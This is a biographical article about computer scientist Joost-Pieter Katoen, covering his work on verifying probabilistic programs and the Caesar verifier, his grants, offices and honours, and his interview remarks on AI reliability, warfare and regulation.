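Benjamin Kaminski and Christoph Matheja, who were both in Katoen's group by 2016, did much of this work. Kaminski earned his doctorate in Aachen in 2019 with a thesis on weakest-precondition calculi, and now works at Saarland University and University College London. Matheja was at the Technical University of Denmark by 2023. Both still publish with Katoen.

Kaminski, Katoen, Federico Olmedo and colleagues adapted the calculus to running time in *Weakest Precondition Reasoning for Expected Run-Times of Probabilistic Programs* (2016). Their method counts one unit of time for each assignment and each test of a loop condition, adding up the total backwards through the program. For a loop that flips a coin until it lands heads, the invariant gives an expected run-time of at most 5. A direct count agrees, since the loop makes two passes on average, each with a test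 and a flip, and then one final test.

Two programs can each have a finite expected run-time but an infinite one when run in sequence. Suppose the first starts with $x=1$ and flips a fair coin until it lands heads, doubling $x$ on every flip, and the second counts $x$ down to 0. The second program then starts from 2 with probability 1/2, from 4 with probability 1/4, from 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each case adds 1 to the average, so the expected run-time of the two together is infinite, although they stop with probability 1.

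Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, proved that deciding whether a probabilistic program stops with probability 1 on a given input is exactly as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program halts on all inputs. One can confirm that an ordinary program halts on a single input by running it and waiting. A probabilistic program stops with probability 1 if *for every* probability below 1 *there is* a number of steps by which it has stopped with at least that probability, and no finite amount of waiting can confirm infinitely many such claims. Halting on all inputs has the same form, since for every input there must be a number of steps after which the ordinary program halts. The probabilistic problem is no harder for all inputs than for one, but deciding whether the expected run-time is finite on all inputs is harder.

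They also proved that a computer can approximate an expected value from below, by working through more and more of the possible runs, but in general not from above. This is partly why invariants are useful, since upper bounds are the easiest bounds to get from them.

Both papers predate Katoen's ERC grant. The Excellence Initiative of the German federal and state governments supported them, and the EU project MEALS also supported the 2015 paper.

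### FRAPPANT

In April 2018 the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funding body for frontier research, awarded Katoen an Advanced Grant for "Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs", or FRAPPANT. The project ran from 1 November 2018 to 31 October 2024. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, RWTH Aachen received the whole budget of 2,491,250 euros.

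The stated aim was "predictable probabilistic programming". According to the proposal, probabilistic programs steer autonomous robots and self-driving cars and are increasingly used in AI, but methods for verifying them are still at an early stage. The project was meant to develop techniques for finding invariants, comparing and repairing programs, and computing exact inferences from data.

In the University of Twente's *Making 'uncertain software' predictable* (2018), Katoen argued against relying on simulation because one doesn't know when to stop simulating, and because simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour under extreme conditions. The doubling program is an example of the first problem, since the average of its simulated run-times would never converge.

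The publication list at CORDIS has about 50 entries, about ten of them without Katoen as an author. It includes the paper on the rule for lower bounds, presented at POPL in January 2020. The four researchers also applied the rule to the coupon collector problem, in which someone buys cereal boxes until he has all $N$ different coupons. This takes $N(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N)$ boxes on average, about 29 for ten coupons, and they proved that the expected run-time of a program for this problem is at least that large.

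CORDIS's *Formal Reasoning About Probabilistic Programs*, the project's report on its last 18 months, singles out a different result as "ground-breaking". In a 2021 POPL paper, Kevin Batz, Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja defined a formal language for quantities such as $I$. If a quantity $f$ can be written in this language, so can its expected value after *any* program, including one with loops. A proof therefore never fails just because the language cannot express the invariant it needs, though the theorem doesn't give a method for finding that invariant. Stephen Cook had proved the corresponding result for ordinary programs.

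RWTH Aachen University's *FRAPPANT* describes a method for finding invariants, developed by Batz and others, including Katoen, in which two programs take turns. One proposes an invariant that fits a template, and the other either confirms it or returns a state in which it fails. For the coin loop, the template could be "$n$, plus $b$ if $c=1$", with $b$ unknown. The first proposal might be $b=0$. It fails at $n=0$ and $c=1$, where the quantity is 0 before the pass and 1/2 on average after it. For the test to succeed in that state, $b$ must be at least $\frac12(1+b)$, hence at least 1. The next proposal, $b=1$, is correct. If no value works, the method tries another template. The group reports that the method can beat leading model checkers on some problems.

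Katoen and colleagues at TU Vienna also built a tool that can determine, for many but not all programs, whether they stop with probability 1.

The project's results fit its theoretical aims better than its opening pitch. The report covers randomised algorithms and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on each other, but doesn't mention anyone trying the methods on a robot or car. According to the report, the researchers had concentrated on sequential programs, and concurrent ones were the next challenge. This is a considerable gap because software in a car does many things at once.

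### Caesar

The project's main software is Caesar, a deductive verifier, which checks a proof about a program instead of exploring the program's states one by one. Philipp Schröer is the first author of the main papers on it, and Katoen co-wrote each. Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2023) presented the first version in *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs*. As far as they knew, no such infrastructure for expected values existed before.

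The user gives Caesar a probabilistic program, a claimed upper or lower bound on an expected value, and a proof rule for each loop, typically with an invariant. Caesar works backwards through the program to turn the claim into a formula. It then passes the formula to Z3, a program that checks whether logical and arithmetical formulas can be true. The result is a confirmation, a counterexample or "unknown".

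Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, use a protocol that Katoen had already studied with other colleagues in 1997. A sender transmits a number of packets over a channel that loses 1% of them, and gives up if a packet fails $m$ times in a row. For $N$ packets, the claim is that the probability of giving up is at most

$$1-\left(1-0.01^{m}\right)^{N}$$

With 1,000 packets and three attempts per packet, that is about 0.1%. Storm can also compute this number, but only for one choice of $m$ and $N$ at a time, while a proof in Caesar covers all of them.

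Schröer and colleagues report that Caesar checks most of the programs tested so far almost instantly, which is fast enough for interactive use. That time excludes the slower work of choosing the proof rules and supplying the invariants, which people had already done. The 2026 paper has no new speed comparison because the field still lacks a standard set of test problems.

A second ERC grant, VERIPROB, paid for further development from 1 November 2024 to 30 April 2026, according to RWTH Aachen University's *VERIPROB*. It was a "Proof of Concept" grant, a type meant to bring research results closer to use. The plan on CORDIS was to explore whether Caesar could become a commercial product. It included a market analysis and three technical additions: automatic search for invariants, support for the popular probabilistic language Stan, and program slicing, which finds the parts of a program that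 matter for a given result.

Slicing is the one that was clearly delivered. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) describes an extension named Brutus that removes statements from a program and checks what still holds. In one example, a computer flips a fair coin to choose which of two routes to send a packet along. The first route loses no packets, the second loses 0.05%, and the claim is that at least 99% arrive. Brutus finds that the proof works without the coin flip. Each route meets the target alone, so the claim holds however the computer chooses.

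Another of their examples is a buggy program that should pick one of $n$ items with equal probability but uses the wrong probability at each step. With two items, it picks the second half the time, the first a quarter of the time, and otherwise nothing. The user asks Caesar to prove that no item is picked with probability above $1/n$. This is true, so the program passes despite the bug. Brutus detects that the claim would still hold if the loop ran only once, which strongly suggests that the specification is too weak. No verifier can tell whether a specification matches what its author intended, but a warning like this can prompt the author to check it.

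By 2026 Caesar could also pass some programs with finitely many states to Storm, which treats them as MDPs and needs no invariants. An extension for a widely used code editor shows errors next to the relevant line. In one screenshot, it rejects the guess "$n+1$" for the coin loop with the message that the invariant "might not be inductive". About 60 students used Caesar at a summer school in 2025, and about 80 used it in each of two lecture courses. They told the developers informally that the error messages helped.

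Schröer and colleagues report no industrial users. They list automatic search for invariants, possibly with large language models, and translation from other probabilistic languages as future work. They expect difficulties with larger software projects, especially in machine learning, because programs there rely heavily on continuous distributions such as the bell curve. Caesar's language can sample only from discrete distributions, so users have to encode an approximation by hand.

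## Offices, honours and public statements on AI

Katoen has held at least one university or conference office without a break since 2012. From 2012 to 2015 he was spokesperson of Aachen's computer science department, in effect its head. According to the Leopoldina, he was also spokesperson from 2020 to 2024 for information and communication technology, one of the research areas that the university promotes across departments. These duties took time from his research. In I/O Magazine (2019), a Dutch magazine for computing researchers, he looked forward to five years of working full-time on probabilistic programming with his ERC grant, FRAPPANT, but he held an office in each of those years.

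Katoen held his longest conference post, chair of the ETAPS steering committee, until 2019. Some biographies say he started in 2015, but the Leopoldina and Academia Europaea both give 2013. ETAPS, the European Joint Conferences on Theory and Practice of Software, brings several conferences together in one city each spring. One of them is TACAS, where he and his colleagues presented their first model checker in 2000.

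The KHMW jury that chose Katoen for a prize in 2026 credits him with a leading part in ETAPS, TACAS and four other conference series. One of the four is QEST, where performance analysts and verification researchers meet to discuss the quantitative evaluation of systems. The jury says he has been a chair, steering committee member, editor, organiser and invited speaker, but doesn't say which roles he held at which conferences.

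### UnRAVeL, a doctoral programme on uncertainty

Since 2017 Katoen has been spokesperson of UnRAVeL ("Uncertainty and Randomness in Algorithms, Verification and Logic"), a research training group, which is a type of doctoral programme funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). RWTH Aachen University's *5 million euros for RTG UnRAVeL* announced 15 doctoral posts over four and a half years, shared by 12 research groups in fields from theoretical computer science and robotics to railway engineering and business administration. India Education Diary's *RWTH receives 10.1 million euros to train particularly qualified doctoral students* reports that the DFG later extended the programme for another four and a half years, with 6 million euros for 12 doctoral students. The two periods together run to 2026, which the Leopoldina lists as the end of his role.

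The programme studies how to compute and reason with unreliable information. According to DFG's *GRK 2236*, the uncertainty may come from noisy sensors, untrustworthy web pages or the unpredictable surroundings of a robot or train. It also lists machine-learning components, because they often come with only weak guarantees.

Probabilistic databases are one of its subjects. An ordinary database treats each entry as true, while a probabilistic one assigns probabilities to the "possible worlds" that the entries might describe. Suppose sensors suggest that train A has left its platform with probability 0.9 and train B with probability 0.8, independently of each other. There are four possible worlds:

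- both trains have left (0.72)
- only A has left (0.18)
- only B has left (0.08)
- neither has left (0.02)

If a dispatcher asks whether at least one of the two platforms is free, the answer is yes in the first three worlds, so the database returns 0.98. A thousand trains would produce $2^{1000}$ worlds, far too many to list, so such questions need algorithms that don't check every world one by one.

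Every doctoral student has two supervisors and a written agreement on everyone's rights and duties. The participating professors include Jürgen Giesl, who worked with Katoen on lower bounds for loops.

### Vice-Rector for Teaching and Learning

On 12 April 2024 an assembly of RWTH Aachen University's Senate and Board of Governors elected Katoen Vice-Rector for Teaching and Learning, and he took office on 1 August. The Rector, Ulrich Rüdiger, recalls in the university's *Spotlight* (2024) that Katoen's predecessor, Aloys Krieg, did the job for 16 years, including during the pandemic. Katoen is responsible for teaching at a university that had 45,113 students in the winter of 2024/25. He won a teaching award from the computer science department in 2010.

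It is unclear when Katoen's term ends. Hochschulkompass' *Rheinisch-Westfälische Technische Hochschule Aachen*, an entry in a directory of German universities, gives 31 July 2030 for the Rector and all five vice-rectors. But India Education Diary's *RWTH Aachen Reappoints Professor Ulrich Rüdiger for a Second Term as Rector* describes the Rector's new term, which began on the same day as Katoen's, as a four-year one, which would end in July 2028. Rüdiger's first term lasted six years, and the directory's date may be based on the assumption that his second would too. If the vice-rectors serve as long as the Rector, Katoen's term could end on either date.

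### Academies and other honours

Katoen's main personal honours, apart from research grants and prizes for single papers, all date from 2013 or later.

| Year | Body and honour | What it recognises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | RWTH Aachen University, Distinguished Professor | Outstanding work by one of its own professors |
| 2013 | Academia Europaea, member | Scholarship in informatics, at European level |
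| 2017 | Aalborg University, honorary doctorate | Academic achievement, as judged by a Danish university with a strong verification group of its own |
| 2020 | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), Fellow | Achievements in computing, worldwide |
| 2021 | KHMW, member | Standing in Dutch science |
| 2022 | North Rhine-Westphalian Academy of Sciences, Humanities and the Arts, member | Scholarship in the German state where he works |
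| 2024 | Leopoldina, member | Research in informatics, at German national level |
| 2026 | KHMW, Langerhuizen Lifetime Achievement Award | His work as a whole |

The Leopoldina dates Katoen's ACM fellowship to 2021. He belongs to the class of 2020, which the ACM announced in January 2021, so both years are defensible. The KHMW was founded in 1752 and is the oldest society of sciences in the Netherlands, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Katoen member KHMW*.

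Four of the eight entries are academy memberships. Existing members normally choose new ones, so these honours are good evidence of his reputation among other scientists. They are weaker evidence of how much industry uses his methods, which few academy members could judge.

### The Langerhuizen award

The Langerhuizen Lifetime Achievement Award is worth 25,000 euros, funded from the estate of Pieter Langerhuizen Lambertuszoon, a former mayor of Huizen and Bussum who died in 1918 and left the society a large sum for the natural sciences. The prize has existed only since 2020 and goes to a different field each year. In its call for nominations, KHMW (2025) reserved the 2026 award for computer science and mathematics, after earlier awards in physics, biology, earth science, astronomy, the history and philosophy of science, and medicine. Katoen is therefore the first winner from computer science,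 and he competed only with computer scientists and mathematicians.

The jury's main reason is his part in creating probabilistic model checking, above all because the method both establishes whether a system is correct and calculates how reliable and fast it is. Engineers had usually treated these as separate questions. The jury also praises his algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains and decision processes, and his answers to long-standing questions about the termination and running time of probabilistic programs. It credits him with solving open problems about stochastic Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens, representing for example jobs in a factory or messages in a network, move from place to place after random delays. The remaining reasons are Storm, the textbook and his work for conferences.

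Three professors assessed the nominations, under the chairmanship of Willem Bijleveld, a lay member of the society. They met online on 16 March 2026:

- Wil van der Aalst is a professor at Aachen, like Katoen, and chief scientist of the software company Celonis.
- Rob van Glabbeek works on formal methods at the University of Edinburgh and the University of New South Wales.
- Joost Kok is a vice-dean in Eindhoven and a former dean of the Twente faculty that includes computer science.

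So one juror was a current colleague, and another had run the faculty in which Katoen holds his part-time post. Katoen has also been a member of the society since 2021 and sat on the jury for its interdisciplinary dissertation prize in 2023, according to KHMW's *Prijzenoverzicht 2023* (2024). Dutch computer science is small, and a jury without such ties might have lacked people who know the subject. The jury also only advises the society's board, which makes the final decision. But the ties are a reason to treat the report as a friendly account, and so is its overstated claim about Storm.

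Katoen received the award in July. In remarks to the University of Twente (2026) that did not mention AI, he explained the point of his work with the example of a satellite, which nobody can simply repair once it is in space. He added that his group regularly finds errors in software before it goes into use, and that a car can become dangerous if a sensor sends a wrong signal or the software carries out a steering command incorrectly.

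### The Festschrift

Katoen turned 60 in October 2024, and his colleagues marked the occasion with a three-volume Festschrift, a collection of essays in honour of a scholar. The third volume of *Principles of Verification*, edited by Jansen, Junges and colleagues (2024), appeared on 17 November 2024. The title echoes that of his textbook with Christel Baier.

Seven of the eight editors have worked or studied in Aachen. Sebastian Junges, according to his *CV*, was a research assistant at Katoen's chair from June 2015 to February 2020. Benjamin Kaminski and Christoph Matheja did much of the chair's work on probabilistic programs. Tim Quatmann and Matthias Volk helped build Storm. Thomas Noll had already worked at the chair under Katoen's predecessor. Nils Jansen, who works on safe reinforcement learning and parameter synthesis, supervised student theses by Volk and Quatmann in Aachen. The eighth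 editor, Mariëlle Stoelinga, is a professor at Twente.

The Festschrift's editors are former students of Katoen, and most of them co-wrote the work for which he is known. Several now have research groups or posts at other universities, and they also write papers with one another. The list leans towards his Aachen years because younger colleagues usually organise a Festschrift. Baier and Holger Hermanns, his closest collaborators before 2004, are not among the editors.

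Five years earlier, Katoen had described in *I/O Magazine* how he runs his group. He called himself demanding and compared research to top-level sport, saying his team should play in the Champions League. He said one can ask this of people only if one also pays attention to what they need. As an example, he said the group had arranged a babysitter so that a colleague could bring her child on its annual trip to Austria. In 2017 Aachen had given him its FAMOS prize for supporting young researchers with children.

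### Early remarks on robots and self-driving cars

Katoen's public remarks on AI grew out of his work on verification. When he won his ERC grant in 2018, the University of Twente used the example of self-driving cars, whose software affects people's daily safety, to explain the need for better verification. In *I/O Magazine* the following year, he described a robot that has to move through a room full of people without bumping into anyone. It observes its surroundings and uses machine learning to adjust the probabilities on which it bases its movements. He said that the amount of software in robots, self-driving cars and space missions was growing exponentially, and that a small software error in a safety-critical system such as a rocket, train or nuclear power station could be catastrophic.

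### The AISoLA interview

He gave a broader account of his views to Barbara Steffen at AISoLA, an AI conference that also invites lawyers, psychologists and philosophers. *Let's Talk AI with Joost-Pieter Katoen* (Katoen and Steffen, 2025) doesn't give the date of the interview, but it probably took place at the first AISoLA, held in Crete from 23 to 28 October 2023 (Bernhard Steffen, *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*). The editors' survey of all 30 interviews, *Let's Talk AI* (Steffen, Lee and Steffen, 2025), says a 2023 book came out "last year", so it was written in 2024. Katoen's answers are therefore probably about three years old, and the AI system he repeatedly mentions is ChatGPT.

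He began by saying that he was not an AI expert. He was concerned with AI components in robots, cars and satellites, which must be reliable and not behave in unexpected and dangerous ways. He strongly believed that formal verification could be used to analyse these components. As an example of his own research, he described a robot that must find its way out of a labyrinth without hitting other robots, and in as few steps as possible to save energy. The task is to compute a plan that meets both requirements even though the robot is uncertain about its surroundings.

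A small case shows what such a plan has to weigh up. The robot comes to a junction where one turning leads to the exit and the other into the path of another robot. Beforehand, each turning is equally likely to be the safe one. A sensor identifies the safe turning correctly 90% of the time, each reading costs energy, and errors in different readings are independent. With one reading, the robot gets through with probability 0.9. A second reading doesn't help: if it agrees with the first, the robot does what it would have done anyway, and if it disagrees, the robot has to guess. With three readings and a majority vote, the probability is

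$$0.9^3+3\cdot 0.9^2\cdot 0.1=0.972$$

If the robot must be at least 95% safe, one reading is too few and three are enough. The third is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens 18% of the time. Stopping after two readings that agree is therefore just as safe and takes an average of 2.18 readings instead of three. Researchers model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the controller cannot see exactly which state it is in. Katoen mentioned these models in the interview as a typical subject of technical research.

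He wanted a neural network's output to come with a justification, such as a certificate that people can easily check. This is a familiar idea in his field. If a program reports that 8,051 is not prime, the certificate "83 times 97" lets people confirm it without knowing how the program found out. A loop invariant has the same role in Caesar, his group's verifier. The idea works best where a correct answer can be defined precisely. It is much harder to apply to a decision such as refusing someone a loan, where people may disagree about what is correct.

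Katoen accepted that trust requires fairness as well as correctness. His example was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used software to flag possible abuse of the system, and it discriminated particularly against ethnic minorities. He said that some politicians resigned; the whole cabinet stepped down in January 2021. He also said that people have to be able to rely on what AI components suggest, and "I think we're not there yet." Steffen and colleagues leave this out of their summary on trust, mentioning only his support for reliable components and formal verification.

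Barbara Steffen also asked him to rate AI's future capabilities on a scale from 1, for systems such as ChatGPT, to 10, for autonomous systems that surpass humans. He put his optimism at "a 4 or 5", said that expectations might be too high, and hoped he was wrong. His answer was cautious compared with those of several other interviewees in the series, including the computer scientist Edward Lee and the biopsychologist Onur Güntürkün, who saw no limit to what AI could do.

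He urged caution about the belief that tools like ChatGPT could write software automatically. His scepticism is dated, since AI systems now often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His advice to get a second opinion on their output has held up better. Verification can provide one, because a tool such as Caesar rejects a wrong invariant whether a person or a language model proposed it.

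Katoen worried most openly about the use of AI in war. He pointed to drones and machine learning in Ukraine and in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and feared this use would only increase. He also expected AI to have a large effect on how people live together, and asked what would happen to a business that replaced most of its staff with AI agents. He thought computer scientists should pay more attention to such questions. He was also troubled that AI specialists often cannot explain why their techniques work.

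Katoen said that "we definitely need regulations" to protect human safety, and that politicians and strategists had to share the responsibility with computer scientists. He did not say what the rules should require or who should enforce them. He did not mention human extinction, a pause in AI development or a specific AI law in this interview, or in his remarks to *I/O Magazine* and on the Langerhuizen award. His research does not show his position on these either, since someone who wants proofs for the software in robots could support or oppose a pause. In a motto printed with the interview, he asked for AI that is "safe, reliable and sustainable", but did not explain what he meant by sustainable.

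### AI in Aachen's teaching

As vice-rector, Katoen now also deals with students' and lecturers' everyday use of AI. On 10 June 2026 Aachen held an event on AI in teaching, with about 350 participants on site and online. RWTH IT Center's *A Look Back at the RWTH Talk Lehre 2026* (2026) reports that he spoke about the subject's strategic importance for the university, but doesn't quote him. Other sessions covered practical matters such as copyright, data protection and bias in AI-generated images, because the university was about to add image generation to RWTHgpt, its own AI service.

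Another professor, Malte Persike, moderated the event's closing discussion about AI in bachelor's and master's theses. Many legal and organisational questions were still open. The university was drawing up guidelines with the deans' offices, and in June its committees were reviewing the draft.
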